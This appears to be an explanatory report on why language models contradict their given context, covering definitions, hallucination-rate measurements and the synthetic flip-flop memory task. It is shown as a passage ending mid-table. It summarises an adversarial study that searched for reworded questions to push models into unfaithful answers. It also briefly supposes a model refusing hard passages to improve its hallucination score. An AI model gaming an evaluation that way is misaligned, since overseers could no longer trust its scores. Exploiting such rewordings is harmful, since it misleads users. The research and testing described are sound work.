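# Why language models contradict the text they are given: intrinsic hallucination and synthetic tests of its causes

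## What it means for output to contradict the given context

A language model hallucinates when it produces fluent output that has no basis in the source it should have used. The hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the model's context, which is all the instructions, documents, earlier conversation and data the model receives before it answers. The model had the correct information when it made the error, and a reader can see the conflict by comparing the output with the context. Researchers look for the causes in deployed systems and in small artificial tasks, such as remembering one bit through a long series of distractions.

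Suppose a user gives a model a one-sentence memo, "The budget meeting has moved from Wednesday to Thursday," and asks when the meeting is. The memo's author made a mistake, and the meeting is actually on Friday.

| Output | Against the memo | Against the world |
|---|---|---|
| "It is on Thursday." | Supported | False |
| "It is on Wednesday." | Contradicted | False |
| "It is on Thursday in Room 12." | Day supported; room neither supported nor contradicted | Day false; room may be right or wrong |
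| "It is on Friday." | Contradicted | True |

The answer "Thursday" is faithful to the memo, even though anyone who acts on it will arrive a day early. "Wednesday" is an intrinsic hallucination because the model has picked the wrong one of the two days in the memo. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) includes the same kind of error, in which the context gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres (1,083 feet) and the response gives it as 1,083 metres. "Room 12" is an extrinsic hallucination because the memo neither supports nor contradicts it.

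"Friday" is also an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is true. This tends to happen when a document conflicts with something the model learned in training. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the context dates Google's founding to 2001 and the response gives the correct year, 1998. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated by its definition.

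### Three separate distinctions

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define faithfulness as consistency with the provided source and factuality as agreement with world knowledge. They add that some earlier work took the source itself as the standard of fact, which removes the difference between the two terms.

A *closed-domain* judgment compares an output only with the given context, while an *open-domain* judgment compares it with facts about the world, so the two can give opposite results for the same output. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage that has Sherlock Holmes living at 221B Baker Street and a model that, when asked for the address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because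 it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might accept it as true.

An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the context, while an *extrinsic* one goes beyond it. Either kind can be true or false. "Friday" and "Wednesday" are both intrinsic, though "Friday" is true and "Wednesday" is false. "Room 12" is extrinsic whether or not the organiser booked that room. The two kinds also require different evidence to check. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) describes intrinsic hallucinations as those a checker can detect from the input and output alone. Checking whether Room 12 is the right room would require consulting the booking.

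Liu, Gangal and colleagues put the common structure into a formula. They break an output $y$ into its atomic claims $C(y)$. They then fix a reference world $W$, which may be a document, a database or a simulator, and a policy $P$ that says which source wins when sources disagree. A truth function labels each claim true, false or unknown, and $y$ hallucinates, given input $x$, exactly when

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \ \text{ such that } \ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

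If the memo is $W$ and the policy is that nothing overrides it, "Wednesday" and "Friday" are false and "Room 12" is unknown, so only the wrong days count as contradictions. The result depends on how complete the reference is. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has to press a Submit button on a web page whose code contains only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The code lists every button, so a claim that a Submit button exists is false. If the agent had read only a partial description of the page, the same claim would have been an unsupported addition.

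### How the terms arose and why studies use them differently

In computer vision, according to Ji and colleagues, "hallucination" was first a favourable term for techniques that fill in missing detail in an image. In machine translation research, it came to mean a failure. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) placed hallucinations at the extreme end of translation errors. It described detached output, which is unrelated to the source, and oscillatory output, which gets stuck repeating itself, and traced these two kinds to particular patterns of noise in the training data. By that standard, a translation that gets only a weekday wrong contains an ordinary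 error rather than a hallucination.

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination became established in research on summarization. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators read 500 BBC articles, each with four machine-written summaries and one by a journalist, and mark every span that the article did not support. Anything a reader could infer from the article counted as supported. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented the article by recombining material from it, which is a looser standard than contradiction. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as the likely Labour rival. A system produced the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which Maynez and colleagues classed as intrinsic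 because the article does not confirm it. Under a strict test of contradiction, the phrase would be an unsupported addition.

Their extrinsic hallucinations add material the document lacks, such as the year 2016 in a summary of the same article. The year was correct and also appeared in the journalist's own summary. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained a hallucination of either kind. Most of these were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. A score that combined the two kinds would therefore have mostly measured additions, and could have fallen a lot even if a system contradicted the article just as often.

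Ji and colleagues narrowed intrinsic hallucination to output that contradicts the source. In their example, a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, while the article gives 2019. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) uses the same strict definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination for models that receive their sources in the prompt. The source varies by task. It is the document for a summary, the table for a system that turns tables into prose, and the conversation so far for a dialogue system, sometimes with reference sentences added. Ji and colleagues found that much of the literature on long-form question answering treated world knowledge as the source, so "intrinsic" there meant contradicting facts about the world.

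OpenAI's papers use the closed-domain vocabulary and focus on added information. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe closed-domain tasks as those where the output should contain no information that is absent from the input. They report that their InstructGPT models made up such information at a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines a closed-domain hallucination as one where the model is told to use only the given context "but then makes up extra information that was not in that context". Room 12 is a clear example. The wrong day also counts, since the memo doesn't say the meeting is on Wednesday, so a score based on this definition doesn't distinguish additions from contradictions.

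Definitions diverge further in more recent papers. Bang and colleagues count content that the input does not support as intrinsic, and reserve "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the user's prompt and "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) defines extrinsic output as output that neither the context nor an outside knowledge base can verify. A room number that somebody can look up would not be extrinsic by that definition.

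From here on, this report uses "intrinsic hallucination" to mean only contradiction of the given text, and notes where a study also counts unsupported additions. One reason for separating the two is that they likely have different causes. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a training corpus appear there exactly once, a model fresh from that training should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, because an arbitrary date follows no pattern the model could learn. A lack of information doesn't explain "Wednesday", because the memo gives the day.

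The strict sense also fits the experiments. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) began this line of work with *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. They say they study closed-domain hallucinations, a term in which they include made-up information. But in their task the context always determines which of two symbols is correct, so a model that gives the other symbol contradicts the context rather than adding to it.

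### How a language model uses its context

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token $x_{t+1}$. The system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The first stage of training uses a large body of text to adjust the model's parameters so that the token that came next in the text becomes more probable.

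The training objective does not specifically reward faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues noted that training a summarizer to make the words of a reference summary likely does not necessarily reward faithfulness, and that text contradicting the document can still score as quite likely. After "The meeting is on", both "Wednesday" and "Thursday" are grammatical and occur in the memo, and the faithful answer differs from the contradiction by only one token.

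To choose that token, the model has to move information from earlier in the text to the place where it is needed. Nearly all large language models do this with attention, the central operation of the Transformer architecture. Attention is a weighted lookup. At each position, the network scores the tokens received so far by how well they match what is needed there, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the information stored at the tokens. In the memo, a lookup for the new day might put illustrative weights of 0.90 on "Thursday", 0.07 on "Wednesday" and 0.03 on everything else, so the result would come mostly from "Thursday". If the weights on the two days were swapped, the model would probably answer "Wednesday". A Transformer runs many such lookups in parallel and stacks them in layers, so that later lookups work on the results of earlier ones.

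Recurrent networks, the older alternative to Transformers, read one token at a time and update a fixed-size memory at each step by a rule of the form $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $h_t$ is the memory after reading token $x_t$. The best-known version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997 and learns what to store and what to discard. A recurrent network that had learned to handle such memos would store "Wednesday" and overwrite it on reaching "Thursday", so it would not need to search for the current day later. Its memory is limited, however, and anything it fails to store is lost. A Transformer keeps every token of its context available but has to find the right one each time.

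How well either network does this depends on its training data. Out-of-distribution data differ from the training data in their frequencies, lengths or patterns. Suppose a model learned from short email threads in which the day of a meeting changes once or twice. A thread with forty messages about catering after the last change would be out-of-distribution, and so would one in which the organiser changes the day in nearly every message. Both still follow the training threads' rule that the latest day counts. A model that has learned this rule should pass, while one that relies on a habit that happened to work on short threads may fail. Liu and colleagues build out-of-distribution tests in which sequences that were rare in training are common.

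### Why researchers use synthetic tasks

With real documents, someone has to judge whether a sentence contradicts its source, which is slow and sometimes debatable. Maynez and colleagues trained their annotators through two pilot studies, then collected three judgments on each of 2,500 article-summary pairs. An error that occurs once in ten thousand answers would be too rare to measure in a sample of that size. In a larger sample, modest disagreement among annotators would obscure it.

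A synthetic task removes the need for judgment because the program that generates the context can also record the correct answer. For example, a program could generate email threads in which some messages set the day of a meeting and the rest discuss lunch. The correct reply is the day in the most recent message that sets one, and a line of code can check it. Liu and colleagues test each trained model on more than 300,000 predictions and treat any accuracy below 100% as a reasoning error, which makes sense only when the labels contain no mistakes.

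The generator also lets an experimenter change one thing at a time, such as the number of lunch messages or how often the day changes. Because it draws the day at random, no fact about the world favours one answer. This rules out the "Friday" kind of error, in which knowledge from training conflicts with the context. The experimenter also knows exactly what is in the training data, which is rarely possible with commercial models. When Liu and colleagues gave a plain-English version of their task to models trained by other groups, they could not tell how closely it resembled anything in those models' training data.

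A generated world can be much more complex than a list of days. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose chess positions, where a program can check a statement such as "White can capture Black's queen in one move" against the board and the rules. Claims in free prose are still somewhat harder to check, because they must be extracted from the text before any rule can be applied. The simplest tasks avoid this step by asking for a single symbol.

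That simplicity makes the test unlike ordinary language. A model trained from scratch on generated sequences has seen no ordinary text, and its mistakes may come from its narrow training. Liu and colleagues hypothesized that the lookup failures they observed also occur inside large language models and cause some of those models' closed-domain hallucinations. They wrote that confirming or refuting this was far outside the scope of their paper, in part because nobody had adequate control over the large models' training data.

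## How often deployed models contradict their source, and how this is measured

Researchers usually measure hallucination in a deployed model by giving it a passage, asking it for a summary based only on that passage, and checking the summary for claims the passage does not support. The rate depends heavily on which passages they choose, who checks the summaries and what counts as an error. Almost all published rates count unsupported additions along with contradictions, so they do not measure intrinsic hallucination alone.

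### From a passage to a hallucination rate

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, has published a ranking of language models since 2023. Its post *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The model receives a passage and an instruction to summarize it in at most 20% of its length, using only the information given and inferring nothing. If the passage is unusable, the model should reply with a set sentence of refusal.
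2. A detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares the summary with the passage and produces a score between 0 and 1.
3. A score below 0.5 marks the whole summary as hallucinated.
4. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's summaries that HHEM marked. Refusals do not enter this rate, and Vectara reports them separately, because a model could otherwise improve its score by refusing the difficult passages.

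Other studies replace HHEM with human annotators or a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge. Some methods also split the summary into separate claims and check each one.

Because one wrong claim is enough for a whole summary to count as wrong, longer summaries are at a disadvantage. If every claim had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10% of summaries with ten claims would contain an error, and about 18% of summaries with twenty. Two models with the same error rate per claim can therefore get quite different scores if one writes longer summaries.

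### What human readers find

The most careful human labelling of this kind comes from Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*. Several of them worked at Vectara, and they started from summaries that ten models had written for its leaderboard. Annotators marked each suspicious stretch of a summary and gave it a label. These examples are adapted from their instructions:

| Label | Passage | Summary |
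|---|---|---|
| Questionable | Our train arrived 2 hours and 45 minutes late. | Their train was nearly 3 hours late. |
| Benign | President Biden visited Japan today. | Joe Biden was in Japan today. |
| Unwanted, intrinsic | I ate the pizza. | I tossed away the pizza. |
| Unwanted, extrinsic | I ordered a pizza from downstairs. | The pizza is yummy. |

"Questionable" covers cases on which reasonable readers disagree. "Benign" covers claims that the passage does not support but common sense, logic or world knowledge does. Some contradictions could also be labelled benign. If the budget memo wrongly said "Thursday" and a summary corrected it to "Friday", an annotator who knew the correct day might call the change benign, even though it contradicts the memo.

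Bao and colleagues wanted difficult cases, since detectors already catch the obvious ones. They ran five automatic detectors over the summaries and favoured passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed passages with stray captions, advertisements and other noise, 75 passages and 750 summaries remained. Eleven annotators labelled the summaries, with two or three people on each batch.

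Even these annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, often disagreed at first. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When annotators worked alone, alpha could be as low as 0. After they discussed their differences, with no obligation to change their minds, it rose to 0.749 for telling consistent summaries from those with an unwanted hallucination. With "questionable" as a third category, it was 0.582.

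GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unwanted hallucination, at 40% of summaries, and Qwen2.5-7B the highest, at 73%. The passages were picked for their difficulty, so these rates are far above what a user would meet on ordinary text. The rates also depend on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place at 48% when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but fell to seventh at 83% when questionable and benign ones counted too.

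The published rates count intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations together as "unwanted", so the share of errors that were contradictions cannot be calculated from them. In two of the examples given, every detail in the summary comes from the passage, but one is attached to the wrong thing. In the first, the passage said that the actress Sheryl Lee completed a revival of *Twin Peaks* in 2016 and gave 2017 in brackets after its title. The summary said she reprised her role in 2017, which the annotators labelled intrinsic. In the second, from the annotators' instructions, the passage gives the weights and lengths of goldfish and koi, and the summary gives the goldfish's weight as the koi's.

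GPT-4o made a related mistake with a passage that mentioned two works called "Hourglass", a song by Disclosure and an album by James Taylor. Its summary put Disclosure's song on Taylor's album. Under the strict definition this is an unsupported addition, because the passage doesn't give the song's album, but it also comes from wrongly combining two parts of the text.

### How reliable automatic judges are

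Human labelling is too slow for a leaderboard of more than a hundred models, so the published rates mostly come from automatic detectors. Bao and colleagues tested many of these detectors on their 750 summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries a detector catches and the share of good summaries it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The best detector scored 62.31%. Most detectors failed mainly by passing summaries that contained an unwanted hallucination.

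That result understates how well detectors work on ordinary text, because the researchers had selected passages on which the detectors disagreed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) made a wider comparison across four collections, and no method averaged 78% or more. With the same instructions, GPT-4o reached 85.1% on summaries from RAGTruth, another human-labelled collection, and 62.5% on FaithBench.

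Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge, a judge that receives human-labelled examples along with the summary it has to assess. The examples are other models' summaries of the same passage, with the spans that annotators marked, the labels they chose and the relevant parts of the source. This probably helps because models tend to make errors in the same places in a passage. If an annotator marked a misplaced date in one summary, for example, the judge can check that date in the new one.

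Tamber and colleagues gave each judge nine of the ten labelled summaries of a passage as examples and had it assess the tenth. They left out summaries labelled benign or questionable. The best judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8% without examples and 84.0% with them. With examples, it caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones. Its balanced accuracy fell to 77.6% when the benign and questionable summaries were included and counted as errors. The method works only for passages that people have already annotated.

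A judge with 84% accuracy is good enough to compare models whose hallucination rates differ a lot, but it can distort low rates. Suppose FaithJudge had the same accuracy on ordinary summaries, 5% of which contained a hallucination. It would flag about 17% of the summaries, and roughly three quarters of those flags would be false alarms. FaithJudge is likely more accurate on easy summaries than on FaithBench, but its errors could still account for a small difference between two models near the top of a ranking.

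The measured hallucination rate also depends on which model judges the responses. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses by o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 of them as hallucinated (6%), o3-mini itself flagged 64 (13%), and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94 (18%). The judges agreed more on how the three models ranked. All of them, including Llama 4 Maverick itself, ranked Llama 4 Maverick last, but they disagreed on whether o3-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash came first.

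### Rates for recent models

By 2025 the leading models' scores were too close together near the top of Vectara's original leaderboard to separate the models well. In November 2025 Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones and reported much higher hallucination rates. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. The lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model. These rates are the share of summaries that HHEM flagged for any reason, so a summary with an invented detail counts the same as one with a contradiction.

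Half of the articles in the original dataset had fewer than about 217 words, while those in the new one run to as many as 32,000 tokens and cover law, medicine, finance and technical manuals. One sample explains how pin settings on an electronic device determine the way it starts up, so a model summarizing it has to keep track of which pins control which option. Vectara rated about half of the new articles as highly complex, and the models did consistently worse on these. Rates also tended to rise with length. But Vectara changed the instructions to the models at the same time, and it now uses a commercial version of HHEM, whereas Tamber and colleagues describe the earlier leaderboard as using the open version. The increase therefore doesn't measure the effect of harder articles alone.

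Vectara measured hallucination rates above 10% for several reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The high rates of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and similar models have led to reports that reasoning makes models worse at sticking to a source. Vectara's comparison doesn't establish that reasoning caused the errors, because the models also differ in size and training. A better test would run the same model with reasoning switched on and off, and compare summaries of equal length.

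Other results don't fit a general rule either. When Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge to rank twelve models on a mixture of tasks, the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate, at 7.6%. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, came fourth, ahead of GPT-4o, but o3-mini was also the judge. These rates count any hallucinated response, whether it contradicts the source or adds to it, as well as responses that fail to do the task.

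The same model can get very different results on different tests. The grounding test in Google's FACTS benchmark checks whether a model's answers stay within a document it has been given. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 31% of this test, compared with 13.6% of Vectara's. The 31% includes unsupported additions as well as contradictions, so it is not a contradiction rate.

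The companies that build the models also publish hallucination rates, which likewise depend on how they run the test. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its announcement first gave a rate of 4.2%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI lowered this to 2% the same day, and lowered the rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance, and it continued to revise the hallucination rate. A general hallucination rate can be compared with Vectara's only if the models in both tests were given a source. OpenAI's figures suggest that newer models hallucinate less overall, but they don't measure how often the models contradict a document.

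### What an explanation has to account for

The hallucination rates Vectara reports rise with article length, but Bao and colleagues found that, for most of the models they tested, the share of unwanted hallucinations fell as passages grew longer. In a sample of errors on short passages, they found that models often added information the source lacked. A two-sentence passage leaves little to summarize, which might encourage a model to add material. The two studies also cover different ranges of length. Half of the FaithBench passages have fewer than 184 words, and very few of its data points lie beyond 400.

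Both findings could be true if additions are common on very short texts and other errors become common on long ones. This is a guess, because no published rates separate contradictions from additions at each length. Part of Vectara's trend may also come from its limit on summaries, which is 20% of the article's length. Longer articles can therefore have longer summaries, with more claims that could be wrong. A long context can't be the only cause of contradiction, because models also mix up details in passages of a few sentences.

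The task makes a large difference as well. Tamber and colleagues supplemented the FaithBench summaries with three tasks from RAGTruth: summarizing articles, answering questions from passages, and describing a business from a structured list of its attributes. FaithJudge flagged these shares of responses:

| Model | Difficult summaries (FaithBench) | Other summaries | Question answering | Business descriptions |
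|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 13% | 12% | 51% |

The columns count any hallucination. They do not give everyday rates, because the researchers dropped RAGTruth sources on which none of the original six models had hallucinated. The comparison between models is more informative. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did nearly as well as GPT-4o on the ordinary summaries but hallucinated in half of its business descriptions, a difference that a single hallucination rate would hide. A business description has to include many separate values from the data, such as opening hours or whether there is parking, and the model can get any of them wrong or add one that isn't there.

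Rewording a question can make a model's answer less faithful to the same source. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, tested five open and five closed models on 100 questions from each of three datasets. They searched for rewordings that kept a question's meaning but led the model to an unfaithful answer. On FaithEval, a dataset whose passages are deliberately false, GPT-5-mini's share of faithful answers fell from 72% to 22%. With the same search method, it fell from 94% to 72% on questions about long financial documents and from 100% to 76% on a general dataset with shorter passages. Some models lost more, such as MiniMax-M2.1, which fell from 98% to 46% on the financial documents.

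These results are worst cases. Sharma and colleagues searched for wordings that would cause a failure, so an ordinary user who rephrases a question would see far fewer errors. They tested mostly small models without extended reasoning, and left open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way. Among the models they tested, larger ones gave more faithful answers to the original questions but were not consistently harder to mislead by rewording.

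Their rates also cover more than contradiction, despite the title. An automatic classifier sorted the failures and could give one failure several labels. For the closed models, about 23% of the failures involved refusing, hedging or claiming that the passage lacked the information. Between 29% and 36% involved a bad inference from evidence the model had otherwise used correctly, and between 11% and 16% involved misreading the passage. A language model did the main judging here too. On a sample of 150 cases, it agreed fairly well with two human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80 for one and 0.86 for the other.

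Even so, the result narrows down the possible causes. Only the question was reworded, not the passage, and the model had usually answered the original question faithfully. It could therefore find and use the right information in the passage, but did not do so reliably. An account of intrinsic hallucination has to explain why a model that can retrieve a detail correctly sometimes returns a different one.

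## The flip-flop task, which asks a model to remember one bit

In the flip-flop task, a model reads a long string of symbols, some of which set a single bit to 0 or 1, and has to report the bit's latest value. It is about the simplest setting in which a model can retrieve the right detail nearly every time but occasionally return the wrong one. Liu and colleagues introduced the task in 2023, and several groups have since used it to test new network designs.

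### Writes, reads and ignores

A flip-flop string is a sequence of pairs, each containing an instruction and a bit. The instruction `w` (write) stores the bit that follows it, while `i` (ignore) leaves the stored bit unchanged, whatever bit follows. The bit after `r` (read) must equal the stored bit. Every string starts with a write and ends with a read. In an email thread about a meeting, a write would be a message that sets the day, an ignore would be one that mentions another day in passing, and a read would be a reply that gives the day last set for the meeting.

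Liu and colleagues give one string that follows the rule and one that breaks it:

| Pair | Legal string | Stored bit | Illegal string | Stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `w 0` | 0 | `w 0` | 0 |
| 2 | `i 1` | 0 | `i 1` | 0 |
| 3 | `i 0` | 0 | `w 1` | 1 |
| 4 | `r 0` | 0, as reported | `r 0` | 1, not as reported |

In the second string, `w 0 i 1 w 1 r`, the third pair replaces the stored 0 with 1. A model that completes the string with 0 contradicts its context, because nothing after that pair changes the bit. Once a model has learned that a bit follows every instruction, every wrong answer to a read contradicts the context in this way.

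To generate strings, Liu and colleagues choose an even length $T$ and probabilities $\mathbf{p} = (p_w, p_r, p_i)$ for write, read and ignore instructions, which add up to 1. The first instruction is always a write and the last always a read. They draw each instruction in between independently with these probabilities, and flip a fair coin to choose each bit after a write or an ignore. They call this distribution $\mathsf{FFL}(T, \mathbf{p})$. In their main experiments, $T$ is 512, which makes 256 pairs, and writes are as likely as reads. The ignore probability then fixes the other two, so $\mathsf{FFL}(0.8)$ means that 80% of the instructions are ignores, 10% are writes and 10% are reads.

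A model can train on these strings in two ways. In the generative or "noisy" mode, it predicts every next symbol, as a language model does with ordinary text. Most of the symbols are random, and for those it can at best learn the probabilities. In the deterministic or "clean" mode, training scores only the bits after reads, the only symbols the context determines. Liu and colleagues report results for the clean mode. In smaller experiments with the noisy mode, training took slightly longer and led to the same kind of failure.

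### How the ignore probability sets the difficulty

With writes and reads equally likely, the chance that an instruction is a write is $p_w = (1 - p_i)/2$, and writes come on average every $1/p_w$ instructions. Liu and colleagues trained on $\mathsf{FFL}(0.8)$ and tested on three sets of strings:

| Test set | Ignore probability | Instructions per write | Writes per string | Strings | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
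| Same as training | 0.8 | 10 | about 26 | 1,000 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 0.98 | 100 | about 3.5 | 100,000 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 0.1 | 2.2 | about 115 | 3,000 | 345,781 |

In the sparse set, the model often has to look back much further than it did in training. The chance that the last $k$ instructions contain no write is $(1 - p_w)^k$. For a read at least 100 instructions into the string, the chance that none of the last 100 is a write is about 1 in 38,000 at the training setting and more than 1 in 3 at the sparse one. The ignored pairs in between also carry bits, and about half of these differ from the bit the model must remember.

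The gap can be shorter than this suggests, because the correct bit also appears after every read since the last write. A model could copy it from the most recent of these, and would then have trouble only with a long unbroken run of ignores. At the training setting, the chance that 100 ignores in a row precede a read is $0.8^{100}$, or about 1 in 5 billion. A training run of the usual length contains roughly 4 million reads, so it almost certainly contains no such case. At the sparse setting, the chance is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%.

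The dense set is hard for a different reason. The last write is usually only two or three instructions back, but the model has to pick it out from over four times as many writes as a training string has, and about half of them store the other bit. A network that looked only at the last few dozen symbols would do well here and fail on the sparse set, so it is useful to test on both.

Neither set changes the rule, and every legal string has some chance of turning up in training.

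### Why one bit matters

The device that this task asks a network to imitate is older than computers. In 1918 the physicists William Eccles and F. W. Jordan described an electronic circuit that stores one bit, and circuits of this type, called flip-flops, became a basic component of digital memory. In mathematical terms, a flip-flop is a finite-state machine: it is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each input moves it to a state that depends only on the input and the present state. A flip-flop has two states and three inputs:

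| Input | New state if the old one was 0 | New state if the old one was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Write 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

In the language, `w 0` and `w 1` set the state to 0 or 1, and any pair that starts with `i` or `r` leaves it unchanged. A write permanently erases the old value, because the new state is the same whatever the old one was. The order of writes also matters, because only the last one determines the state. Liu and colleagues note that the flip-flop is the smallest system of operations, including one that does nothing, with both properties.

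This one-bit memory is a building block for larger ones. In 1965 the mathematicians Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a cascade of simple parts can simulate any finite-state machine. Some of the parts are flip-flops, and the others shuffle their states reversibly. Each part receives the input and the states of the parts before it, but nothing from later parts.

A machine that reads flip-flop strings one symbol at a time is a cascade of two flip-flops. When a 1 arrives, the machine should store it only if the instruction before it was a write. The first flip-flop records whether it was, and the second holds the stored bit, which changes only when the first indicates a write. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) uses this arrangement to prove that a two-layer state space model, a modern kind of recurrent network, can solve the task for strings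 of any length.

Flip-flops alone can be combined to build every finite-state machine that never has to count in cycles. They can't track whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s, for example, because each new 1 has to reverse the stored answer, and a flip-flop can only switch to a fixed value or keep its current one. Sarrof and colleagues show that a large family of state space models, including the widely used Mamba, can handle exactly the finite-state tasks that flip-flops can.

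So a network that learned flip-flops reliably would have the parts for a wide range of tasks, and one that failed at them would have trouble with any task that needs a memory it can overwrite. But the theorem only shows what can be built from flip-flops. It does not show that when a network is trained on ordinary text, its abilities are made of them.

Carrying in addition shows how an everyday task might use such a memory. In right-to-left addition, a pair of digits that adds up to 10 or more sets the carry to 1, a pair that adds up to 8 or less sets it to 0, and a pair that adds up to 9 leaves it unchanged. In 2023 Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add 9991999919909993 and 6109199190990097. It answered 16101199100890090, but the correct sum is 16101199110900090. An adder that lost the carry twice, each time just after a pair adding up to 9, would produce exactly this wrong answer. GPT-4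 may have made the same mistake, but Liu and colleagues picked the example because the model failed on it, and GPT-4 writes its answer from left to right, so it may not add this way at all.

### What the trained models did

Liu and colleagues trained Transformers in 64 sizes, with two to eight layers. Their baseline had six layers, eight parallel lookups (attention heads) in each layer and 19 million parameters. This model is tiny compared with a commercial language model but has the same basic design. Each training run had 10,000 steps, with 16 newly generated strings per step, or about 82 million symbols in total. They trained the baseline 500 times to see how much the results depended on chance.

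The converged models made no errors on strings like those in training. A few runs with two-layer networks or badly chosen training settings did make errors, because they never learned the task properly. Someone who tested a converged model only on strings like those in training would have concluded that it had learned the rule.

Most runs made errors on the sparse and dense sets, though a few ended with none on either. The models still answered most sparse reads correctly, often over distances far longer than those in training, so they had learned something close to the rule. Errors occurred over both long and short distances, and the error rate varied widely between runs that differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's initial parameters and the strings it trains on. Liu and colleagues varied the two separately and found that both affected the outcome. Within a single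 run, the error rate on rare strings rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next while performance on ordinary strings stayed flat.

Liu and colleagues named these errors *attention glitches*, a term they define more generally as the failure of a trained attention-based network to carry out a "hard retrieval" perfectly. A hard retrieval selects one item by a definite criterion, such as "the most recent write", and returns exactly that item. The name suggests that attention causes the errors, but the main experiment measures only the whole network's answers. It can't show which attention head went wrong, or whether the fault was in attention or in the layers that process its output. They also examined single attention heads separately, and found that attention can be spread too thinly or settle on the wrong write.

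The comparison with a recurrent network is the best evidence that the Transformer's design matters. A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters, about 140 times fewer than the baseline, was trained for 500 steps instead of 10,000. It made no errors on either test set in any of 100 runs. Larger LSTMs also made no errors in smaller experiments. This makes sense because an LSTM can carry the current bit in its memory, so the number of ignores since the last write matters much less.

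Other groups have since found the same overall pattern, though the details depend on how the Transformer represents position. Attention by itself takes no account of the order of the symbols, so designers usually add information about where each one is. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, trained small four-layer Transformers, modelled on Meta's Llama 3, with several such methods. The figures are the share of strings in which the model got every read right, averaged over four random seeds:

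| Position information | Same as training | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.97% | 0.15% |
| A learned vector for each position | 100% | 90.6% | 27.4% |
| A learned value for each distance | 100% | 70.5% | 41.2% |
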